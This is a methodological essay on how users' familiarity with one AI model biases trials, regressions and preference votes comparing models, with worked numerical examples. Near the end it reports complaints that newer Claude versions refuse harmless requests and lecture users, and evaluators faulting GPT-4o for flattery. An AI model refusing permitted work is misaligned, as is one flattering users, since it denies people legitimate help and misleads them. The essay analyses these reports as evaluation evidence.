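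Users' own accounts are sometimes a better choice than fresh ones. If a company wants to know how its staff would do with each model next month, the fair comparison is between A with their existing set-ups and B with whatever the company can convert in time. Researchers who want results both with and without the set-up can randomly assign some users of A to their own accounts and others to fresh ones. The difference between the two groups' results shows how much the set-up contributes. In a trial that lasts for months, memory should probably stay on for both models, since building it up is part of normal use.

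The version of each model should also stay fixed. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse many more requests during the planning of a study, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If scores with model B rise in the fourth week of a trial, researchers can't tell whether people have become better at using B or the company has improved it. If a provider won't guarantee a fixed version, researchers can run the same short set of prompts on both models every day and look for sudden changes in the responses.

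### What training costs

Training narrows the gap in familiarity, but it also makes participants less like real users. A trial in which everyone practises for 20 hours shows what people can do after that much practice. Visitors to a council's website will never have it, and most office workers won't get it in a structured form. Surgical researchers disagree about the same trade-off. According to *Interventions in randomised controlled trials in surgery*, strict requirements for experience may be of little value in a trial meant to reflect routine practice, but some researchers think surgeons who are still learning should never take part.

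The guidelines warn against giving the AI group extra training, because nobody could then tell whether the AI or the training had helped. When both groups use AI, equal training avoids that objection, but its content can still favour one model. A trainer who has used A for a year will tend to teach techniques that work well with A. General lessons about prompting improve people's overall skill with AI but do little to close the gap between their familiarity with A and with B. It is safer to have an experienced user of each model teach that model, or to let people practise by themselves with feedback on their results.

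Long training also makes some people drop out, which creates the same survivorship problem as in Anthropic's data. If the people who find B frustrating leave, B looks better than it is. Researchers should therefore report how many people left each group, and test all participants at least once before training to learn how those who later left had been doing.

Choosing when to start a trial is also difficult. *Assessment of learning curves in complex surgical interventions* (Papachristofi, Jenkins and Sharples, 2016) describes this problem for new operations. A trial that starts before surgeons have mastered the new technique may give a distorted estimate of its value, but once they have mastered it, they may no longer be neutral about which operation is better. *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis of surgical randomised controlled trials* (Cook, 2009) gives an example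 of the first problem, in which a newer operation for stomach cancer had more complications than the older one and critics argued that the surgeons were still learning it.

Cook also distinguishes the learning of individual surgeons from that of the whole profession, which refines a technique over time. Users of a new AI model likewise learn both individually and collectively. In the model's first weeks, few guides to its faults exist, so even diligent participants have little to learn from. Delaying the trial would help, but AI models change faster than surgical techniques. If half of a model's traffic has moved elsewhere after six weeks, as Vercel's data suggest, a trial with eight weeks of training may give an accurate estimate for a model that many customers have already replaced.

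One of the practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that studies often confuse how well people can use AI for a task now with how well they will do once they have had years to improve. A trial can partly address both questions by testing people on the first day and again after practice. The tests need different tasks of equal difficulty, because people also improve at tasks they have seen before. In the example with the two curves, such a trial would find A faster by 6 minutes on the first task and B faster by 2.7 minutes on the fiftieth. Each buyer could use the figure that fits how long they expect to keep the model.

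## Estimating the effect of familiarity from the results

Even a well-designed trial can end up with more regular users of one model than of the other. If the researchers recorded which model each participant normally uses, they can estimate from the scores how much familiarity affected them.

### Two groups of users, two models

Suppose habitual users of A and habitual users of B each try both models on tasks of equal difficulty, with these invented results:

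| | Score with A | Score with B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of A | 78 | 70 | 8 |
| Users of B | 69 | 75 | −6 |

Let D be A's lead among people who are equally familiar with both models. Let F be the gain from familiarity, and assume for now that it is the same for both models. Users of A have this gain only when they work with A, and users of B only when they work with B. Subtracting each group's two scores removes the group's ability, as in the score equation, and leaves

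D + F = 8 for users of A

D − F = −6 for users of B

Adding the two lines gives 2D = 2, so A is better by 1 point. Subtracting them gives 2F = 14, so familiarity is worth 7 points. A study of only A's users would have put A ahead by 8 points, and a study of only B's users would have put B ahead by 6.

The four scores also show which group is more able. Without the 7 points from familiarity, users of A would score 71 with A and 70 with B, and users of B would score 69 with A and 68 with B, so users of A are better by 2 points with either model. An expertise-based trial, in which everyone uses their usual model, would put A ahead by 3 points (78 to 75), 2 of which would come from the difference in ability between the groups.

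Most trials recruit a mixture of users. If a share p of the participants normally use A and the rest normally use B, A's average lead is

p(D + F) + (1 − p)(D − F) = D + (2p − 1)F

If 80% of participants normally use A (p = 0.8), A's apparent lead is 1 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.2 points. The bias is zero when p is 0.5, and B appears better when fewer than 43% of participants normally use A. If some participants normally use neither model, 2p − 1 becomes the share who use A minus the share who use B.

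The estimate of D depends on the assumption that F is the same for both models. In the first section's example, A led by 2 points among its own users and trailed by 4 among B's, so the method above would give D = −1 and F = 3. But B was better by 3 points for new users, and practice added 5 points with A and only 1 with B. The estimate of −1 is halfway between A's lead on first use (−3) and its lead after practice with both models (+1). Two equations can't determine three unknowns, so researchers who want both gains need a third group of people who are new to both models. That group's scores give D directly, and the other two groups' scores then give a separate F for each model.

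### A bound for published comparisons

With this formula, readers can make the first section's rough check more exact, even for a published comparison that did not record familiarity. If the study found a lead of L for model A, then D = L − (2p − 1)F, so the ranking reverses when

F > L / (2p − 1)

For a published lead of 4 points, the thresholds are:

| Share of participants who normally use A | F needed to reverse the ranking |
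|---|---|
| 100% | more than 4 |
| 90% | more than 5 |
| 75% | more than 8 |
| 60% | more than 20 |
| 50% or less | no gain is large enough |

A reader who doesn't know the share can assume the worst case, in which everyone normally used the winning model. The ranking is then safe only if F is smaller than the lead. Since the published lead has a margin of error, it is better to compare F with the lower end of the lead's confidence interval.

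Deciding which values of F are plausible is harder, because no study has measured the gain from months of practice with one text model. In most of the experiments described earlier, prompts tuned to a model beat prompts borrowed from another model by about 2 to 3.5 points. Anthropic's long-standing users succeeded about 4 points more often than newer ones, though this could have several causes. On that evidence, familiarity could easily explain a lead of 2 or 3 points if most participants knew the winning model. It probably could not explain a lead of 10 points unless the losing model had a specific problem that an experienced user would have known how to fix.

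*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) provides a real example of one model's lead over another on which to try this. Participants answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from an unnamed chatbot, randomly chosen to be either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. When the models answered without users, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate. Its lead fell to 9 points among people who could consult the chatbot straight away, and to 5 among people who first had to answer each question on their own.

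Probably many participants had used ChatGPT, which offered GPT-4o, and few had used Llama. If 70% normally used ChatGPT, 5% normally used Llama and the rest used neither, F would have to exceed 7.7 points to reverse the 5-point lead and 13.8 to reverse the 9-point lead. Effects that large seem unlikely for this task. Chang and colleagues found that users often caused errors by asking a related but different question, for example by leaving out information that a mathematics problem needed. That would hurt with any model, so avoiding it takes general AI skill or domain skill.

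GPT-4o would therefore probably still lead without the familiarity bias, but the size of its lead is less certain. If familiarity added 3 points, the bias would be about 2 points, which is small compared with a lead of 25 points but 40% of a lead of 5. Comparisons that involve users can be more affected by this bias than benchmarks, partly because the gap between the models may be smaller when users are involved.

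### Learning and sorting

F contains both learning, which is familiarity in the proper sense, and sorting, which is the advantage people have because they picked a model that suits them. The discussion so far has treated F as learning alone. Sorting occurs because people choose their models and tend to stay with one that suits them. For example, someone who likes to give short instructions may settle on a model that fills in the details well, and would have done better with that model from the first day.

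Learning and sorting both bias a comparison when one model's users are overrepresented, so the bound above applies to either. But they have very different consequences for a company that wants to move its users of A to B. These employees now score 78 with A and 70 with B. If the 7 points are all learning, practice with B will eventually bring them to 77, one point below their current score with A. If 4 points are learning and 3 are sorting, they will reach 74. If all 7 are sorting, they will stay at 70 however long they practise.

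There is good evidence that people deliberately choose models by task. Anthropic found that paying users chose Opus, its most capable class of model at the time, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. API users matched the model to the value of the task about twice as strongly. This means that someone's hours with a model are concentrated on the kinds of task they think it does well, though it doesn't show that people also find the model that suits them personally.

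To separate learning from sorting, researchers have to assign people to models at random. They could run the trial of new employees described earlier, with a random half practising on each model, and test everyone on both models at the end. People whom A suits would then be spread evenly over the two groups. If A leads by 5 points among those who practised with it and trails by 3 among those who practised with B, the same calculation as before gives D = 1 and F = 4, and this F is all learning. The other 3 of the 7 points among habitual users would then be sorting, provided that the habitual users and the new employees had practised about equally.

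Tracking the same people over time is a weaker substitute. A person's fit with a model stays roughly the same as they practise, so a rising score with model A suggests learning. But people practise more when they are getting good results, and the company may update the model during the study.

### A regression with hours of practice

Dividing people into users of A and users of B throws away information, since one person may have spent ten hours with a model and another a thousand. A regression can use the hours themselves. It also copes with tasks of unequal difficulty and with people who did different numbers of tasks. A suitable one for two models is

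score with A = user + task + D + b(A) × log₂(1 + hours with A) + match + noise

score with B = user + task + b(B) × log₂(1 + hours with B) + match + noise

The logarithm means that each doubling of practice adds the same number of points, so the second hour matters far more than the hundredth.

| Term | What it means |
|---|---|
| User | How well this person does with either model |
| Task | How easy this task is with either model |
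| D | A's lead among people who have practised with neither |
| b(A) and b(B) | Points gained with that model for roughly every doubling of practice with it |
| Match | How much better or worse this person does with this model than their practice predicts |

Statisticians call this a mixed-effects regression because it includes both fixed and random effects. The fixed effects are D, b(A) and b(B), which are single numbers that apply to everyone. The random effects are the user, task and match terms, which differ from person to person or task to task. The regression estimates how much they vary, and when it has little data on someone, it pulls that person's estimate towards the average. If some tasks suit one model better than the other, researchers should add a term for that too.

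When each person uses both models, the user term absorbs anything that helps equally with both. So b(A) measures only what practice with A adds to scores with A beyond what it adds to scores with B, which is very close to the definition of familiarity.

The regression does not correct for sorting. If people spend more hours with a model that suits them, b(A) combines the effect of that match with the effect of practice. Randomly assigning practice solves this problem here too.

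Readers also need to check which users the coefficient for the model describes. In a simpler regression with only the model, the type of user and the combination of the two, this depends on how the researchers code the type of user. If they code users of B as 0 and users of A as 1, the coefficient is A's lead among users of B, which is −6 in the example above. If they code the two groups as −0.5 and +0.5, it is the average of A's leads in the two groups, which is +1. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, recommends the second coding for anyone who wants an average over both groups. A reader of his post describes a study that found a benefit in small hospitals and roughly none in large ones, but reported a benefit for hospitals in general because the researchers read the coefficient for small hospitals as the effect across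 all hospitals.

### How learning curves change the answer

Separate values of b(A) and b(B) give each model its own learning curve, which can change which model wins. Suppose the users in the two-group example have each spent 127 hours with their usual model and none with the other. That is seven doublings, since log₂(1 + 127) = 7. If practice adds 1 point per doubling with both models, then F is 7 and A leads by 1 point at any equal level of practice.

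But the same four averages would result if a doubling added 1.4 points with A and 0.6 with B, and B were better by 1.8 points on first use. Users of A would still find A better by −1.8 + 7 × 1.4 = 8 points, and users of B would still find A worse by 6.

| Hours of practice with each model | A's lead if the curves are equally steep | A's lead if A's curve is steeper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −1.8 |
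| 3 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| 15 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 127 | 1.0 | 3.8 |

In the second story, B is better until users have had about four hours of practice, and A is better after that. B is therefore the right choice for visitors to a council's website, and A is the right choice for staff who will use the model every day. No analysis of the four averages can show which story is true. The regression can do so only if participants differ in how much they have practised, so a trial should include some people with a few hours' experience as well as beginners and veterans.

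### What has been measured

Few studies have estimated how the difference between two models varies from user to user. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) comes closest. It fits a regression of this general kind to ChatBench data from 667 people and 396 questions, with terms for the user, the question and the model. It estimates each person's ability separately for working alone and working with AI.

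GPT-4o raised accuracy by 24 percentage points on average and Llama by 16, with overlapping intervals. An earlier summary by Riedl and Weidmann gave 29 and 23 points for the same number of participants. These revisions of 5 and 7 points show that an estimate from a complex regression can change by as much as the effect of familiarity.

Riedl and Weidmann also tested whether GPT-4o's advantage over Llama depended on how able people were when working alone, and found no sign that it did. The estimate was 0.02 on the log-odds scale, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17. At an accuracy of about 70%, a difference of 0.17 equals 3 to 4 percentage points for each unit of ability. The interval therefore rules out large differences, but not ones that would matter between two closely matched models.

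Skill at working with AI, by contrast, helped more on questions that the model tended to get right by itself. On a question that was one standard deviation easier for GPT-4o, a person one standard deviation above average in this skill gained roughly an extra 0.5 in log-odds, or about 10 percentage points at that accuracy. A stronger model may therefore help skilled users more than unskilled ones. If so, subtracting one model's score from the other's does not completely cancel the effect of general AI skill.

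None of these figures measures familiarity. That would require a term for the compatibility between each user and each model, which Riedl and Weidmann write out but say they cannot estimate from their data because each person used only one model. If everyone had used both, a trial with hundreds of people could have estimated how much compatibility varies, but nine questions per model would be too few to determine which model suits a particular person. At 70% accuracy, a score from nine questions has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 22.

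They found a correlation of only 0.34 between people's ability when working alone and their ability with AI, or 0.64 among participants who answered twice as many questions alone. So a test without AI is a rather poor way to check or adjust for differences between users of A and users of B in their ability to work with AI. Tasks with a third model that is new to everyone, the other check suggested earlier for expertise-based trials, should work better.

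It is also unclear how much of people's ability to work with AI comes from experience. People whose prompts took more account of what the AI knew got better results. Riedl and Weidmann doubt that this merely reflects past use of chatbots, since the same person also got better answers on questions where they did this more than usual. That is a fair argument about changes from one question to the next, but it does less to explain why some people are better than others overall, and they accept that other stable differences between users could explain the link.

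### How the estimates go wrong

Hours of use, like months, are a crude measure of what someone has learned, and it isn't clear which hours to count when someone uses an agent. Some programmers in METR's second trial had trouble reporting their time because they worked on something else while the agent ran.

Random errors in the measure of practice make its effect look too small, so the regression corrects too little. Suppose only 60% of the variation in recorded practice is real. A true gain of 7 points would then appear as 4.2. In the pool where 80% normally use A, the regression would subtract 0.6 × 4.2, or about 2.5 points, from the observed lead of 5.2, leaving A with a lead of 2.7 instead of 1. The researchers might then wrongly believe they had removed the bias. They can reduce the error by using account logs, or by measuring practice in more than one way and checking how well the measures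 agree.

Another mistake is to adjust for something the model causes. If B often gives incomplete answers, people will send it more messages. A regression that includes the number of messages compares conversations of equal length, so it may compare an easy task done with B to a hard one done with A, which hides part of B's weakness. Riedl and Weidmann treat the number of turns in a conversation as a sign of effort, but more turns were associated with worse answers, probably in part because people kept asking when an answer was poor.

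Measuring experience in hours can cause the same problem. Becker and colleagues added the hours each programmer had used Cursor before the trial to the time they spent on tasks with AI during it. Programmers whom AI slowed down would therefore build up hours faster than those it helped, which could hide a benefit of practice. It is safer to adjust only for experience from before the trial, and to measure practice during the trial by the number of tasks completed.

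Small samples are the most common obstacle. Familiarity shows up as an interaction, meaning that the effect of the model depends on the user. As the previous section explained, detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an overall lead (a main effect) of the same size. The interaction here is 2F, the difference between A's lead among its own users and its lead among B's users. With equal groups, detecting F therefore takes as many people as detecting D if F and D are the same size, four times as many if F is half of D, and sixteen times as many if F is a quarter of D.

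The title of Gelman's post refers to the last case, in which a study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. Estimates that did reach significance would be more than three times too large on average. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives total sample sizes of 664, 2,656 and 10,624 for interactions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15 standard deviations. A familiarity gain of 0.09 standard deviations, as in the image-copying experiment, would produce an interaction of 0.18 and need about 7,400 people by the same rule. A crossover trial might need only 1,500 if people's scores on the two models have a correlation of 0.6.

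Most researchers will not have that many participants, so they should report an interval for F, not just whether it is significant. They can then use the upper end of the interval in the bound. If a trial finds that familiarity adds 2 points, with an interval from −3 to 7, readers should check whether the ranking would hold if familiarity added 7. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises testing the interaction instead of running a separate test in each group. With separate tests, A's lead may be significant among A's users but not among B's simply because the trial included fewer of B's users.

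Finally, dropout can distort the estimate of F as well as the comparison between the models. In METR's second trial, some programmers were less likely to complete a job when told to do it without AI, and one completed none of those jobs. In the two-group example, suppose half of A's 100 users do 2 points better with A than with B, and the other half do 14 points better, for an average of 8. If 25 users in the second half give up on B, the average among those who remain is 6. The calculation then gives F = 6 and D = 0, so it no longer shows A ahead of B.

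Researchers can still use the scores that these 25 people got with A in a mixed-effects regression, but they have to assume that the missing scores with B would have resembled those of similar people who stayed. They can check how much the result depends on this assumption by trying extreme values. If A's lead among those who left was between 0 and 20 points, its average lead among all 100 users of A was between 4.5 and 9.5. D is then between −0.75 and 1.75, so the trial cannot show which model is better. METR suggests shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay to keep people from leaving, and fixed tasks would stop participants from choosing which work to submit.

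## Collecting preference votes and ratings

Many comparisons ask people which answer they prefer rather than scoring their work. The best known is Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site ranks the models by these votes. Familiarity with a model can affect which answer voters choose, even though they don't need any skill with either model to vote.

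### From votes to scores

Arena can't simply rank models by the share of votes they win, because some face stronger opponents than others. Instead it uses the Bradley-Terry method, which gives each model a rating R such that

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

Software computes the ratings that make the actual votes most likely. The 400 comes from the Elo system for rating chess players, so people often call the results Elo points. *GenAI Arena* (2024), which describes a similar site for models that generate images and video, uses the same scale and counts a tie as half a win for each model.

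Only the difference between two ratings matters. If A wins a share w of its votes against B, then

R(A) − R(B) = 400 × log₁₀(w / (1 − w))

Suppose A and B are equally good, but 10% of voters recognise A as their usual model and always choose it. The other 90% split evenly, so A wins 10% + 45% = 55% of the votes. This gives A a lead of about 35 Elo points.

| Voters who always choose A | A's share of votes | A's lead in points |
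|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 3 |
| 2% | 51% | 7 |
| 5% | 52.5% | 17 |
| 10% | 55% | 35 |
| 20% | 60% | 70 |

These numbers are large for a leaderboard. The documentation for *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's ranking software, includes a sample table in which five neighbouring models from 2025 are less than 14 points apart. If 5% of voters were loyal to the lowest-ranked of these models, their votes could lift it above the other four.

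Extra votes from the same kinds of voter don't make Arena's leaderboard more representative, though Arena tells visitors that the more they vote, the more "reliable and representative" it becomes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that the Bradley-Terry method assumes the votes are an unbiased sample.

If other voters are equally loyal to B, the two groups offset each other, and only the difference between their shares matters, as in the earlier formula for mixed pools. But the shares are unlikely to be equal. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants and found that 58% mainly used ChatGPT and 25% mainly used Gemini. Arena's voters may differ from the general public, but a pool drawn from these users would include more people who mainly use ChatGPT than people who mainly use Gemini.

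### Recognising a model by its style

Hiding the models' names prevents voters from favoring a model out of loyalty only if they can't tell the models apart by their answers. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed that software can. They trained a classifier that identified which of five models had written an answer with 97.1% accuracy. Much of the signal was in the choice of words, since the classifier did almost as well when the researchers shuffled the words at random. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the answers.

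People do much worse. When the researchers tried to tell just two models apart themselves, they were right only 60% to 70% of the time, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*. Guessing would have given 50%. If some people recognise a model for certain and everyone else guesses, that accuracy means 20% to 40% recognise it.

Combining the middle of that range with Zou's figures gives a rough estimate of the possible bias. If 30% of ChatGPT users and 30% of Gemini users recognise their usual model and always vote for it, ChatGPT's net advantage is 0.3 × (58% − 25%), or about 10% of voters, which gives the 35-point lead in the example above. But most people who recognise a model probably still judge its answer on merit. If only one in five of them votes out of loyalty, the lead falls to about 7 points. The recognition rate is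 also very uncertain, because it comes from a passing remark about a few researchers who knew which two models to expect. Arena's voters could be shown any of a large number of models, though each voter only has to recognise their own.

Practice with AI makes a big difference to a similar skill, telling AI writing from human writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine people to judge articles, half written by journalists and half by AI. The four who rarely or never used AI for writing identified 56.7% of the AI articles but also mistook about half of the human ones for AI, so they were more or less guessing, although they felt confident. The five who often used AI for writing identified 92.7% of the AI articles and mistook about 4% of the human ones for AI. Over five rounds and 300 articles, the majority vote of these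 five was wrong only once.

Most of this seems to be a general skill at detecting AI text. In the second round, Claude wrote the AI articles instead of GPT-4o, and three frequent AI users who had never used Claude still identified nearly all of them. A fourth, also new to Claude, identified 24 of the 30 AI articles, down from 29 in the first round, and mislabeled nine of the 30 human articles as AI, up from none. This person relied heavily on words that AI overuses but didn't know which ones Claude overuses, and that knowledge is part of being familiar with a model. Another annotator did well on GPT-4o and Claude but identified only five of 30 articles by o1-Pro, a model that had just come out.

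The larger *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) also found that frequent users could tell AI text from human text, with 87.6% accuracy over about 9,000 examples in nine languages. Neither study asked people to name the model. Recognizing AI text doesn't help an Arena voter tell the two models apart, because both answers come from AI. But the results suggest that heavy users, who may well be overrepresented among people who vote on AI models for fun, notice far more about style than casual users.

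Software can still easily recognise some recent models. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models to Claude Opus 5.5. It named the right company for 98% of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for no more than 35% of those from eight other companies. It usually attributed texts by the Chinese model Kimi K3 to Claude. If human voters make the same mistake, some votes cast out of loyalty to Claude would go to Kimi.

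### Familiar questions and familiar conventions

Familiarity can also affect votes when voters don't recognise either model. Voters write their own requests, often in a way that suits their usual model, and both models receive the same request. These requests are less polished than the tuned prompts in the benchmark experiments, so the usual model's advantage is probably smaller than the 2 to 3.5 points measured there. Researchers could measure it by collecting requests from users of model A and users of model B, then asking people who use neither to vote on the answers to both sets.

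Voters also choose what to ask about. Zou found that people use Claude for a third of coding tasks, although most people's main assistant is ChatGPT or Gemini. Votes on programming questions therefore probably come from a different mix of users than votes on recipes, so familiarity bias could favour one model in the programming ranking and another in the overall ranking.

Users may also get used to a model's conventions. Someone who has read a thousand answers with a bold heading and five bullet points may come to see that format as thorough and a plain paragraph as careless. Style does influence votes. According to *VisionArena* (2024), which ranked models that answer questions about images, the top open model ranked where it did largely because of its response style rather than its ability. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), annotators tended to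 prefer GPT-3.5 to the newer GPT-4o. A review of 60 answers suggested that GPT-4o was wordier and less engaging.

Neither study shows that people learn these tastes from their usual model. Some people may already prefer short answers and have chosen a model that gives them, which is the sorting described in the previous section. Yunusov, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Matters*, had 32 people work with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. One personality type strongly preferred GPT-4 and another favoured Claude, although the two models' average helpfulness ratings were similar. The details are uncertain because there were only eight people of each type, but people could differ in these ways before using either model.

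Heavy users may also tire of the phrases their usual model repeats and prefer a rival simply because it sounds different. Familiarity with a model's conventions could therefore raise or lower its ratings, so a study has to measure the effect separately for each model.

### What people expect of a model

Many ratings aren't blind. Companies ask customers to rate answers inside a product that displays the model's name, and employers ask staff whether they liked the new assistant. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues tested how much a model's description affects such ratings in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026). They randomly assigned 162 people to one of six models, three GPT (GPT-3.5 to GPT-5) and three Claude (Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4). Before starting, each person saw a page that described either the actual model or a stronger or weaker one from the same family. For example,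 someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5.

Participants then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny phrases from sets of initials. Before they began, those who expected a better model than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a worse one. Using the model narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Whether the model had met people's expectations and whether they had gained confidence in working with it predicted how their opinion changed, but how well they did on the tasks did not.

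The descriptions also changed how people worked. On the task with initials, people who expected a strong model sent more messages, which were shorter and mostly orders, and they stuck closely to the model's wording. People who expected a weak model wrote longer messages and treated the work more as a collaboration.

Morabito and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the descriptions had no effect on the quality of the finished work and that only the real model mattered. Each step up in the real model raised quality by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step up in the description, from undersold to accurate or from accurate to oversold, raised it by 0.14 (p = 0.276). This implies an interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.4, so the study can't rule out an effect several times as large as the 0.09 that people gained by adapting their prompts in the image-copying experiment.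 It does show that descriptions affect ratings more than they affect the quality of the work.

The researchers also found that people who used chatbots often were just as susceptible as people who rarely did. But they asked about chatbots in general, not about GPT or Claude, so we can't conclude much about familiarity with a particular model. Someone who has used GPT-5 for months might well notice if a page labeled GPT-3.5 as GPT-5.

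Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to public leaderboards, which they argue measure expectations at least as much as ability. This goes beyond their experiment, because participants saw a name and a sales pitch, while Arena's voters see neither until they have voted. The conclusion therefore applies only to Arena voters who recognise a model despite the anonymity. The paper partly concedes this when it notes that anonymity works only if users can't identify a model from its answers.

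Expectations can also bias a comparison against the model people think is better. In the experiment, opinions of oversold models fell with use and opinions of undersold ones rose. A company running a trial would therefore favour the model with the worse reputation if it measured how much its staff's opinions improved, and the model with the better reputation if it looked only at the final ratings.

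### Complaints after a model is replaced

Complaints are the most visible ratings. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest and found several different complaints. The protest is therefore not proof that GPT-5 was worse, or that people were merely used to GPT-4o. About 13% of the posts described dependence on GPT-4o for work. These users had learned its quirks, developed ways of prompting it and built routines around its output, and they lost the benefit of this overnight. About 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion, and 6% expressed both.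 Others wrote that GPT-5 was less creative and less reliable, or objected that OpenAI had taken away their choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so the percentages describe the most vocal users, not ChatGPT's users in general.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and likewise found that people valued what they had built up through long use, but also doubted that the replacement was good enough. OpenAI later accepted that some users needed more time to move their work and that some preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. The need for more time is about familiarity, while the preference for GPT-4o's style could reflect habit, lasting taste or attachment. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) sets out the case for attachment, describing the protest as a form of grief rather than a considered judgement about lost ability.

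Lost familiarity, attachment and real regression predict different results if researchers compare the old and new models properly.

| Explanation | With names hidden | After a month with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Lost familiarity | The old model leads among its own users, especially on their own prompts, but not among newcomers | The lead shrinks |
| Attachment | Most of the old model's lead disappears, unless its users recognise it | A lead with names shown may fade slowly or not at all |
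| Real regression | The old model leads among newcomers too | The lead remains |

A fourth pattern would appear if the old model's users had a lasting preference for its style. They would still favor it with the model names hidden and after a month of practice.

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, ran one of two blind tests that compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 soon after the change. It paid 490 people to hold 850 conversations on personal topics, such as venting and sensitive advice, with two unnamed models answering each prompt. The participants preferred GPT-4o in 48% of the conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% ties. This 5-point gap could be due to chance, since its margin of error with 850 conversations is more than 6 points, but Surge AI calls it a clear preference.

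Even if the gap is real, loyalty to GPT-4o among a net 5% of evaluators would be enough to produce it. Many of the evaluators had probably used GPT-4o, but Surge AI doesn't report which models they usually use. But the evaluators also described differences that newcomers would notice. They found GPT-4o warmer and more casual, but marked it down for flattery in 9% of cases, compared with 2% for GPT-5.

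The other test was a website where anyone could choose between pairs of answers. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* reports that a slight majority of those who posted their results preferred GPT-5. People choose whether to post, so this is weak evidence. The site's anonymous creator had told both models to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which". This made the test fairer but also removed much of what people missed about GPT-4o, such as its long, effusive replies full of emojis.

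Both blind tests used short, new conversations. They can show which model's answers people prefer in that setting, but they can't reproduce a routine built over months. They also don't address the complaint that OpenAI should have let people choose.

The complaints about Claude in mid-2026 are harder to interpret because there is less data. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026), a journalist at Android Authority, wrote in July that newer versions had begun to lecture and to refuse harmless requests. Grush found Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 the worst, and had few problems with Opus 4.6 and 4.7. In a poll of 168 readers, 36% agreed that Claude pushed back too hard, 14% had run into the problem once or twice, and 39% had not noticed it. These readers were not a random sample, because they had chosen to click on a headline about Claude getting worse.

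Grush's experience has more than one possible explanation. Sonnet 5 refused to help with a story about aliens who cast doubt on religious history, then accepted the same prompts in a new conversation. So at least part of the problem was randomness, and a single refusal doesn't show that a model has changed. Grush suspects that Anthropic tightened its safeguards, which would be a real regression for a novelist. But Grush also says that wording matters and that Claude interprets vague requests in the worst way. Requests that were clear enough for Opus 4.6 may be too vague for Sonnet 5. If so, users could recover part of what they had lost by learning to explain their requests more clearly.

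A replay test could distinguish between these possibilities while the old versions are still available. Researchers would run a few hundred old requests twenty times each on the old and new versions, then repeat the test after experienced users of the new version had rewritten the requests. If the new version refuses more of the old requests but no more of the rewritten ones, users can recover what they lost by adapting. If it refuses more of both, the change is a real loss for people with such requests, though Anthropic may have intended it.

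### How to run a fairer vote

Hiding the models' names is the easiest step and removes most of the effect of reputation. Hiding names also matters when AI models are the judges. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) swapped the names on answers by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The highest preference score in the study, 60.7%, came from Gemini judging ChatGPT's answers under Claude's name.

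Researchers should also ask raters to guess which model wrote each answer, to check whether hiding the names worked. It is better to do this with a separate set of answers that nobody votes on. Guesses made after a vote are unreliable because people may assume that the answer they liked came from their favourite model, and asking before the vote encourages them to think about which model wrote each answer.

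The next step is to make the answers look alike, most simply by instructing both models to write plain text of about the same length. In Sun and colleagues' tests on four open models, asking for plain text lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%, and asking for short answers lowered it to 93.0%. People may rely more on visible formatting than software does, so the instruction could hide more from them. Arena instead leaves the answers unchanged and adjusts for style in its calculations. Either way, researchers should publish the results with and without the correction, since customers will read the answers with their normal formatting and may have good reasons to prefer one style.

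The data should also include each rater's usual model and roughly how long they have used it. Even account logs can be misleading about this. From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive conversation, regardless of the user's selection, so some people who thought they were talking to GPT-4o were also becoming familiar with a different model.

With that information, researchers can report the vote for each group. Suppose the pool has the same mix as Zou's survey, with A in ChatGPT's place and B in Gemini's, and the votes come out like this:

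| Voters | Share of the pool | Votes for A | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of A | 58% | 58% | 56 |
| Users of B | 25% | 44% | −42 |
| Users of neither | 17% | 51% | 7 |
| Everyone | 100% | 53.3% | 23 |

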